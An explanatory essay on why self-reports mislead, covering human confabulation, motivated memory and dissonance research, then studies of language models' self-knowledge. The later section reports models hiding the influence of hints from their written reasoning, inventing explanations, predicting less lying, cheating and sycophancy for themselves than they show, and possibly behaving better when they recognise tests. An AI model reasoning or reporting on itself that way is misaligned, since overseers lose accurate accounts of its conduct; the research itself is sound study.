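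In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues confirmed the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people but questioned this explanation. In an earlier study by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel and colleagues found that people reported trying to get inside their own heads about as much as inside other people's (4.38 and 4.35 out of 7). But both studies relied on people's accounts of how they had reached a judgement, which Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to distrust.

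Mandel and colleagues think the questionnaires may create much of the blind spot. Participants read descriptions that present people in general as biased, so they sensibly rate the average person as biased, but they get no such information about themselves. Self-ratings did vary more than ratings of others, as this theory predicts, but they probably would anyway, because people differ from one another and there is only one average person. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Pronin's students didn't claim to be less prone to the planning fallacy than their classmates.

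The blind spot doesn't seem to reflect a real advantage over other people. Mandel and colleagues tested people for six of the biases, and for five of them found no sign that those who claimed a bigger advantage over others were any less biased.

### Are good intentions evidence?

People can see their own intentions but mostly have to judge others by their conduct. Vazire suggests that this is why bullies don't recognise that they are bullies. They feel insecure and want people to like them, and because of those feelings they don't see how nasty their behaviour is.

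Intentions are still evidence. They help us classify an action, since treading on someone's foot by accident isn't aggression. Epley and Dunning's later experiments suggest that intentions also help to predict behaviour.

Intentions are better evidence of some traits than of others. Kindness depends partly on what a person tries to do, so Elena's wish to help her colleagues is some evidence that she is kind. Hardly anyone tries to be biased, so not wanting to be biased is poor evidence of being fair. Even when judging her own kindness, Elena should weigh her intentions by how reliably she has acted on them.

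### What makes self-reports more accurate?

Studies of students' deadlines and churchgoers' time diaries suggest that consulting a record of one's own behaviour can reduce the average bias in self-reports. Because records differ from person to person, a good one should also help self-reports rank people more accurately, but these results concern averages and don't show that it does.

People should also show less mean-level bias if they predict what someone else would do and adopt that as the prediction for themselves. Epley and Dunning's students would have cut their average error by about two-thirds this way. But if everyone adopts the same figure, the predictions can't be used to rank people by generosity. In the truth and bias model, d shrinks but t falls to zero. Subtracting the group's average error from each person's own forecast would remove the bias and keep the ranking, but this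 requires knowing the error in advance. People may also resist using others' behaviour as a guide to their own, as Epley and Dunning's participants did.

Some remedies seem to do little for either kind of accuracy. Vazire reports that small doses of feedback barely change people's views of themselves. More constant feedback may work better, which would explain why people judge their language skills so well, but this evidence comes from comparing abilities, not from an experiment. Kruger and Dunning's short logic lesson did make poor performers lower their estimates, perhaps because it taught them to find their mistakes instead of just telling them how they had done. MacCoun's participants described the influences on their judgements no more accurately when told to pay careful attention, though a single instruction is a weak test of what months of attention training might achieve.

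Asking people who know the person can improve rank-order accuracy. In the recorder study, self-ratings and others' ratings each contained some information that the other lacked. Given the average correlations, weighting the two equally would raise the correlation with behaviour from 0.26 to about 0.31. Vazire and Mehl cite a study in which spouses' ratings of heart-failure patients' efficacy helped predict who would survive the next four years, even after researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings.

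Asking friends is a poor way to reduce mean-level bias, because friends flatter. Wood, Harms and Vazire found in *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests* that what people say about others also depends partly on what they are like themselves. Even close acquaintances see a person in only a few settings. Elena's colleagues may never have seen her with her family, and if they all heard about the same bad morning, their shared opinion of her temper may rest on that one event.

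Friends are better at ranking people than at grading them, so it makes sense to ask them for comparisons. If Elena wants to know whether she is good at calming angry tenants, she could ask colleagues on different shifts whom they would send to deal with one. That would probably tell her more than asking her best friend whether she is good at it.

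## Why would a mind rationalise and flatter itself?

Elena's colleagues can tell her how good she is with angry tenants, but not why she misjudged it. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for such errors. Elena may have drawn an honest conclusion from poor evidence, or she may be protecting her opinion of herself. She may hold a flattering view of herself because believing it helps her convince other people. Or making sense of her own actions may teach her something useful, even when her explanation of them is false. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

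| Explanation | The error should be larger when | The error should be smaller when |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from poor evidence | Information is missing or one-sided | People get better information |
| Protecting self-regard | The truth would hurt | The truth reflects on someone else |
| Persuading others | There is someone to convince | There is nobody to convince |
| Learning from one's own actions | Instinct, habit or custom produced the action | The action was plainly arbitrary |

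### Honest inference from poor evidence

In *Self-Perception* (1967), Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes by noticing what they do, as an outsider would. He used the idea to reinterpret an experiment from Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs. Festinger and Carlsmith then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from -5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, those paid $20 rated them -0.05, and those who hadn't had to praise them rated them -0.45.

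Bem argued that someone who praises a task for $20 evidently wants the money, while someone who praises it for $1 probably means it, and that a student can draw the same conclusion about himself. Bem played other people a recording about one student's session, and they too guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than one paid $20. Outsiders could therefore make the inference, although that doesn't prove that the students did.

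This theory alone doesn't predict that people will flatter themselves. If errors came only from poor evidence, people should underrate themselves about as often as they overrate themselves, unless the evidence is one-sided. Feedback often is one-sided, because people are polite. Suppose Elena deals with 20 tenants, of whom ten are pleased with her and ten are not. Eight of the pleased tenants tell her so, but only two of the others complain. From what she hears, she would conclude that 80 per cent of her tenants are pleased. If she knew that 80 per cent of pleased tenants speak up and only 20 per cent of displeased ones do, she could work out that there are ten of each, so polite feedback misleads only people who don't allow for it.

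A good test is to look at people who get frequent, accurate feedback that nobody has softened. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets studied managers at a chain of food and drink shops who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their rank each time. The managers still overestimated how well they would do. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with more flattering memories tended to make more overconfident predictions.

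Poor evidence can't fully explain this result, because these managers had received good evidence. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain it well either, since it should have produced unflattering errors as well as flattering ones.

### Memories that protect self-regard

Florian Zimmermann tracked this process from the start in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). Participants took an intelligence test in groups of ten and estimated their chances of being in the top half. Zimmermann then told them whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen members of their group. He asked some of them for a new estimate soon afterwards and others a month later.

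At first, both good and bad news affected people's estimates. A month later, good news still did, but the effect of bad news had faded. People also recalled bad news less accurately. Paying them more for accuracy reduced the bias, so what they remembered depended partly on the money at stake.

Ryan Carlson and colleagues tested memory for selfish acts in five experiments with 3,190 people (*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, 2020). Participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and later tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when accurate answers earned them money. The error occurred mainly among people who had given less than they themselves considered fair. It disappeared when participants did not feel responsible for the unfair division.

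Someone who gave nothing can only misremember by recalling a larger amount, so some of the error among the least generous may be unrelated to self-regard. But that limit applies whether or not people feel responsible, so the difference that responsibility made is the best evidence in these studies that people misremember to protect their opinion of themselves.

### What happened to cognitive dissonance

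In the best-known theory of this kind, which Festinger proposed in 1957, people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they often change a belief to get rid of it. A student who has misled someone for $1 can't use the money as an excuse, so he decides that the tasks were fun after all.

Bem's theory predicts the same result without assuming any tension. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested the two explanations in *Dissonance and the Pill* (1974) by giving students a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who believed the pill would make them tense did not change their opinions, apparently because they blamed the pill for the tension they felt. Bem's theory doesn't predict that, but the experiment was small, as were many others on dissonance.

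By then, researchers had mostly switched from varying the payment to varying the freedom to refuse. They reminded some students that writing the essay was voluntary and told others to write it. They expected that students who felt free to refuse would feel more responsible and so change their opinions more. One such experiment, by Robert Croyle and Cooper in 1983, had ten people in each of three groups and reported a very large difference of 2.40 standard deviations.

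In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated an improved version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries and recruited 4,898 participants. In most laboratories, students who had to argue against their own views wrote in favour of raising tuition fees. Another group suggested other policies for the university to look into.

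| Average rating | Wrote against own view, free to refuse | Wrote against own view, told to write | Wrote on other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse, from 1 to 9 | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before, from 1 to 9 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after, from 1 to 9 | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Feeling conflicted, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
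| Feeling uncomfortable, from 1 to 5 | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference was -0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.10 to 0.04. The estimates in two earlier meta-analyses were 0.51 and 0.81. Any effect of freedom to refuse in this procedure is therefore very small.

Older studies may have exaggerated the effect by leaving out people who refused to write the essay or argued the wrong side. Vaidis and colleagues point out that these people are likely to be the policy's firmest opponents, so leaving them out makes the sample look easier to sway. In the replication, 11 per cent of the students who were free to refuse did one or the other, compared with 6 per cent of those told to write. But leaving them out didn't bring back the classic result, so this practice explains at most part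 of the earlier findings.

Writing the essay did shift opinions slightly. Students who argued for the policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics, although most still opposed it. They also felt more conflicted, which fits Festinger's original idea but which Bem's theory doesn't predict.

But there is little sign that the discomfort caused the change. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy. Perhaps the firmest opponents felt worst and their views were also the hardest to change, in which case the pattern doesn't refute Festinger's theory. The experiment also can't rule out a simpler explanation, that students who spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of them convincing. For now, the memory experiments are better evidence than the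 essay experiments that people distort the truth to protect their self-regard.

Dissonance theory also does not explain why people would have evolved to have the motive it describes. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) compares the theory to saying that people eat because they are hungry.

### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers offered an evolutionary explanation in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). A liar has to keep track of the truth while hiding it, and may give herself away by looking nervous or hesitating. Someone who believes her own story avoids these problems. If others find out that the story is false, they are also likely to blame her less than they would blame a liar.

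One difficulty is that people are bad at spotting lies, so liars would gain little by deceiving themselves. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most such experiments involve strangers with little at stake, and that people are harder to fool when they know the liar and can ask questions.

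Their theory predicts that people should think better of themselves in private when they are about to convince someone else, and that the extra confidence should make them more convincing. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested both predictions in two experiments with 688 people, reported in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). Participants first did a difficult mental task. Half of them then learned that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. When the researchers asked everyone in private how they had done, this half was more overconfident than the rest.

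Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave participants unreliable feedback on their performance, which made some people more confident by chance. Those people were more persuasive in the conversations that followed, and greater skill can't explain this because chance had raised their confidence.

Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele then studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign them to one side of a motion. *Self-Persuasion* (2022) reports that debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher.

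Debaters may shift their beliefs without any urge to deceive. Preparing one side of a case leaves them with one-sided arguments, just as politeness leaves Elena with one-sided feedback, and they may not allow for the arguments they haven't looked for. The students who argued for higher tuition fees could have changed their minds this way. Participants in the 2019 experiments may also have started rehearsing reasons why they had done well as soon as they knew they would need them. The prospect of persuading someone does make people more confident, and confidence does help to persuade, but it is much less certain that people evolved to deceive themselves for that purpose.

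The persuasion theory also allows for bias when nobody is watching, since someone who expects to need a good opinion of herself in company may hold it all the time. Findings of private bias, including the memory experiments, are therefore compatible with both self-protection and persuasion. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary the audience while keeping the threat to self-regard the same.

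### Learning from one's own actions

Cushman, who ran the moral dilemma experiments with Schwitzgebel, argues that rationalising can make people better at reasoning. The argument has five steps.

1. Instinct, habit and custom influence what people do without working through beliefs and desires.
2. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the actions they produce tend to be useful.
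3. When people reason about what to do, they rely on beliefs and desires, which may lack the information built into those actions.
4. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, people can recover some of that information.
5. If they then adopt those beliefs and desires, they will make better decisions in new situations.

Cushman gives an example from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of it is toxic, but the women don't know exactly why they should avoid it and mostly follow the custom. A mother who asks herself why she avoids a fish may decide that she thinks it is dangerous. That is not why she avoided it in the past, but the fish probably is dangerous, and her new belief may lead her to keep it away from a sick relative too.

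Her inference can follow the rules of probability. Suppose she knows of 100 kinds of fish and believes that ten are harmful. She expects a sensible person to avoid nine of those ten, and also 27 of the 90 harmless kinds for other reasons, such as their taste. A sensible person would then avoid 36 kinds, nine of them harmful. If she notices that she avoids a particular kind, she should raise her estimate of the probability that it is harmful from 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

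But she could learn the same thing without the false story, by telling herself that she avoids the fish because everyone does and that food customs often exist for a reason. Cushman's argument explains why people would learn from their own actions, but not why they would misdescribe their motives. They may do so because it is simpler to treat every action as reasoned than to work out which influence produced it.

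Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a published reply that people rationalise mainly to manage their reputations. If people rationalised to make better decisions, they said, an audience shouldn't matter much and the resulting beliefs should usually be accurate. But people rationalise less when they act in private, and asking them to justify a decision can make it worse. In one study that Altay and Mercier cite, participants who had to give reasons moved towards what others would approve of, becoming more likely to choose a compromise option in Hong Kong and less likely to do so in the United States.

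Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka replied that rationalising sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. If so, it could be useful for the opposite reason to the one Cushman gives. Others, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubted that there was much to explain.

Cushman concedes that the effects in standard experiments are usually small. In one, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another. People then liked the "chosen" destination more, but only by 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman answers that the researchers had assigned the "choice" at random, so a sensible person would learn nothing from it and hardly change her mind. Someone who feels drawn to Greece while leafing through brochures has more reason to ask what attracts her.

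That answer is reasonable, but it means that most existing experiments can't support the theory. Cushman now distinguishes this useful kind of rationalising from the self-serving kind, and leaves the question of how often the useful kind occurs to future experiments. The most direct test would be to train people in a useful habit that they can't explain, ask some of them why they do it, and see whether those people do better on a new problem than the others.

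### Do these errors do any good?

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that flattering errors are normal and healthy. They thought that people's overly positive views of themselves, their control over events and their future help them to be happy, care for others and work productively. Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994) that much of the evidence did not compare people's beliefs with reality, so it could not show that the healthy people were deluded. Someone who is happy and rates herself above average may have real strengths that explain both.

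*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples with a total of 126,916 people. People who enhanced themselves more tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, regardless of sex, age or culture. In studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement also predicted later well-being. This makes it more likely that a flattering self-view contributes to well-being, although such studies can't rule out every other cause.

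The social effects were mixed. Self-enhancers made a good impression on people who had just met them, but people who had known them longer valued them no more than they valued others. Those who exaggerated their competence and drive seemed more forceful but less warm, while those who exaggerated their warmth seemed warmer. Some of the latter group may really have been warmer, because several of the measures in the meta-analysis relied on self-ratings alone.

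Dufner and colleagues warn that measures using friends' ratings as a standard can err in the other direction. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate their own leadership at 6 out of 7. Ann's friend adores her and rates both her leadership and her happiness at 6, while Ben's friend is lukewarm and rates both of his at 4. If we subtract the friend's leadership rating from the self-rating, Ben counts as a self-enhancer and Ann as a realist. Ben also appears less happy, so self-enhancement looks harmful, even if the only real difference is how much their friends like them.

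Apart from any gain in happiness, Bortolotti argues, a false explanation of one's choice can help a person to learn. When a shopper says that she chose the stockings for their quality, she can discuss what makes stockings good, hear objections and connect the choice with her other preferences. The true explanation, that the stockings were on the right, would not let her do any of this, and she has no access to it anyway. Bortolotti does not deny that the shopper is still wrong about herself and may be wrong about the stockings.

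Elena could get most of these benefits without making a false claim about causes. She could say why the job is worth doing and admit that she isn't sure what made her apply, but she would first have to realise that she doesn't know. Bortolotti's argument is therefore a good reason to accept that some confabulations have benefits, though it doesn't give much support for encouraging the habit.

### Which explanations need human motives?

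A mind has reason to flatter itself for self-protection only if it finds some truths about itself unpleasant or has some other stake in thinking well of itself. Flattering itself in order to persuade others makes sense only if their opinions matter and they respond to sincerity or confidence. An agent that met neither condition would have neither of these reasons to flatter itself.

Cushman's explanation would apply to any agent whose actions come partly from sources its reasoning can't inspect, provided those sources tend to produce useful actions. It would apply even if the agent had no pride and was alone. Such an agent could learn from its actions while being wrong about why it took them. But the theory doesn't explain why such an agent would prefer a flattering story to an unflattering one.

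Bem's explanation is the most general. An agent that must describe its actions without a complete record of what produced them has to fill the gaps with inference, and will sometimes be wrong. Its errors will flatter it only if its evidence is skewed in its favour and it fails to allow for that, as Elena fails to allow for the tenants who kept quiet.

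## Do language models' self-reports show the same faults?

A language model learns to predict text. Much of that text is people describing themselves, so the model learns how someone sounds when explaining a decision or a mood. Its developers then train it further to act as an assistant, partly by reinforcing the answers that people prefer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that nothing in this training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, although the training text includes plenty about how AI assistants behave in general.

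A model can produce a self-description that fits somebody else. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including brainstorming and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the answer was most likely an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

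### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can introduce a cause and check its effect more easily with a model than with a shopper, because a model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first time. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and also ask the question without the hint in a separate conversation. If the model reliably answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed that particular answer. The test with the charity's advertisement couldn't show which applicants had applied because of the advertisement's position.

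Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether this "chain of thought" mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that these models also rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

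*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a misleading hint changes a model's final answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same. Reasoning that barely changes can't easily account for the changed answer, so the hint must have affected the answer without going through the written reasoning.

A 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked at when a model settles on its answer. It used probes, simple programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use the hint, and they did so as accurately as another language model that had read the whole chain of thought. This fits post-hoc rationalisation but doesn't prove it. A friend may predict that Elena will take the charity job before she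 has thought it over, even if her thinking is what leads her to take it.

Leaving out a hint is also less serious than denying its influence, as the shoppers denied the influence of position. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that these studies typically test whether models spontaneously mention what influenced them, not whether they can report a particular influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that can copy a hint doesn't need that reasoning. Like the stocking experiment, the hint studies show that explanations can omit a real cause, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

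Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared how a model added two numbers with how it explained its method. One part of the network estimated the rough total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The model had presumably learned to add by predicting correct sums, and separately learned to explain addition from people's explanations. Anyone who knew school arithmetic would have given the same explanation without seeing inside the model.

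### Can a model predict its own answers?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the observer control on language models. They asked a model to predict something about its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether it would continue a number series with an even or odd number. They then gave it that prompt in a separate conversation to see what it did.

At first, models predicted their own behaviour no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of that behaviour, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them,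 though GPT-4o was the more capable model.

When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed to match, even though they hadn't told it about the new behaviour. But the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as stories.

Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that a model might succeed by partly working out its answer and then checking whether it is an even number. This would use information that an observer lacks, but it would reveal only what the model will answer, not why.

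Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald raise two further objections in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). The models had needed special training, and the experiment didn't control for how similar the two models were. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself, so it could predict itself best without introspecting. In their own tests, on judgements about language, Song, Hu and Mahowald found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce.

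### Reporting preferences that nobody described

Common sense and similarity to other models help less when a model's preferences are random. Plunkett and colleagues adapted the weights test that Morris and colleagues had given to people. They invented 100 characters, each with a type of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. They gave each character random weights from -100 to 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights.

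They then asked each model to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't infer the weights from its own choices, because it made those in separate conversations. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights that fitted the model's choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reported by a model that hadn't learned them | 0.10 | -0.01 |
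| Random preferences, after learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before that practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after that practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

After practice, the models came close to the correlation of about 0.80 found in the first human study of homes. But the tests differed, since people reported nine weights of their own without practice, while the models reported five weights for someone they were imitating. For preferences that the models already had, common sense could also have guided both the choices and the reports. A model that predicts Jean Valjean would want cheap cereal will choose it for him and report that price matters.

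Common sense can't explain the results for random preferences. But Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected, because learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes without their examining how they chose.

### Is the report connected to what it describes?

For this reason, Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. The story about the poem fails this test. They argue that Gemini passed it when estimating its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden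 in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". Its estimates weren't always right, but Comșa and Shanahan wanted only to show that introspective reports are possible.

The setting helped cause the correct answers by affecting the sentences, but anyone else who read the sentences could have made the same inference. The model was learning about itself by inference, as Bem thought people do, rather than by introspection in the usual sense.

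In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a connection within the network. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, only on characters' choices and tested it at two stages.

| Correlation | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model's choices and the character's preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between the model's reports and its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

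The model could choose like the characters long before it could report the weights behind its choices. Two smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

A network processes text through a series of layers, and in the later version of the model the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that preferences must be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them. Their experiment on a 40-layer model supports this: it reported its preferences much more accurately when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained later layers too.

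They then made 32 pairs of models, each with one that reported its choices accurately and one that did not, and measured how much each of the newly trained parts contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Accurate models therefore seem to use some of the same parts to report their choices as to make them.

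The scores of individual models overlapped, so the method can distinguish the groups but can't be used to show that a particular model is trustworthy. The researchers also built every accurate model in this comparison on the later version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the later version's longer training might account for some of the difference. An accurate model with a low score may be confabulating in Bortolotti's sense, by giving a true account without grounds for it.

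### Thoughts that the researcher planted

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) tested the connection between a model's internal states and its self-reports by inserting a known state. He recorded the model's internal activity when it was asked about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word. Without this ordering requirement, the model might have noticed the word in its own answer.

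Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best of the many settings Lindsey tried. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never claimed to detect one. The injection also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the successes. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept.

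The failures can look like human ones. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even when it correctly detected an injected concept, it also described how the thought felt. Lindsey could not check these descriptions and suspects they are embellishments.

Another of his experiments resembles the choice blindness studies. Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the reply an accident, whereas most people in the Lund card experiment failed to report the switch. But when Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason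 for thinking of it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect.

The model evidently drew on its earlier internal state, which is the kind of access that introspection requires. Although this gave it real access to one aspect of the choice, that state also led it to claim it had chosen a word it hadn't, and to invent an explanation.

Ratings of feelings seem even less reliable. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reports on eight small and medium-sized models that held 100 conversations each. The researchers trained probes to detect patterns associated with being happy, interested, focused or impulsive, and at each turn asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. Where ratings had a significant positive relationship with the probe's readings, readings taken before the question explained an average of 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and those taken after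 it explained 13.6 per cent.

Asking the question changed the reading, typically by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the model's last reply changed it just as much. The ratings did depend on these internal patterns, since artificially strengthening a pattern usually shifted the rating in the expected direction. But the rating was most closely related in only 9 of 32 cases to the probe for the state it was supposed to describe. A rating is a poor measure of what the patterns were before someone asked, and nobody knows whether they involve any feeling.

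### What models claim they would do

Blandfort and Pawar tested claims about conduct on a larger scale, using nine behavioural tests and nine models from six companies. Six of the models were small or medium-sized. The other three were among the most advanced, and were each run with and without extended reasoning, making twelve entries in all. The tests covered conduct such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating on tasks. To test sycophancy, they measured how often a model in each of many academic subjects abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, then asked the model to predict that rate.

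The study scored a model's predictions by whether they identified the situations in which it behaved worse. The observer control was the same question asked about "capable AI agents in general". The study also tested how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour.

| What the prediction was based on | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
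|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The figures are average correlations with the model's measured behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general. The models' answers correlated barely more with their own behaviour than with other models' behaviour (0.27 and 0.25). The average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53.

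Models also showed no special insight into themselves when given a record of their past conduct. Given its own results in other situations, a model predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. Like Nisbett and Bellows's participants, these models seem to apply a shared theory, in their case about how AI assistants behave. The comparison is most informative where models differ, as on the tests of whether agents follow policies, where up to 97 per cent of the measurable variation between situations was specific to the model. On the test of basic ability, nearly all of that variation was common to the models, so self-knowledge could add little.

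The correlation of 0.04 includes some predictions that were uniform rather than random. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0 per cent of the time in every subject. Unlike the inflated ratings in Leeds, these flattering predictions contained no ranking, so Blandfort and Pawar scored them as zero. When they asked models to compare two situations instead of stating a rate, the correlation rose to 0.22.

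The size of the predictions also showed a favourable bias. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the prompt included the exact questions. On the test of ability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, predictions were higher when the prompt named the model. Blandfort and Pawar also measured the models' behaviour, which showed that the models' predictions about themselves were too low. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of the error. They added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analyses.

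The most advanced models were not clearly better at describing themselves when given a description of the situation. Their average correlation was 0.02 higher on the four tests that allowed a comparison, with a confidence interval from -0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing the models they had been before the training.

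Other researchers have found that models' stated preferences do predict behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite several such studies, including *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, but object that these studies don't compare their results with what anyone could have predicted about AI assistants in general. A model that says it prefers honesty and then behaves honestly may show only that most assistants do both.

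That objection doesn't apply to the random preferences in the weights test, which no general theory could have predicted. The results may differ because the models had to report different kinds of thing. A preference for low ceilings affects each choice between flats, but a tendency to give in to users in 30 per cent of conversations doesn't show in any single conversation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can learn to report something it represents while answering one prompt, but can't look up how often it does something across many prompts. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, or rule out that some models recognised the tests and behaved better than usual.

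### What models think they can do

Overconfidence is easier to measure, because researchers can ask a model for its chance of completing a task and then give it the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with 1,140 programming problems in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Every model they tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling problems they could solve from those they couldn't.

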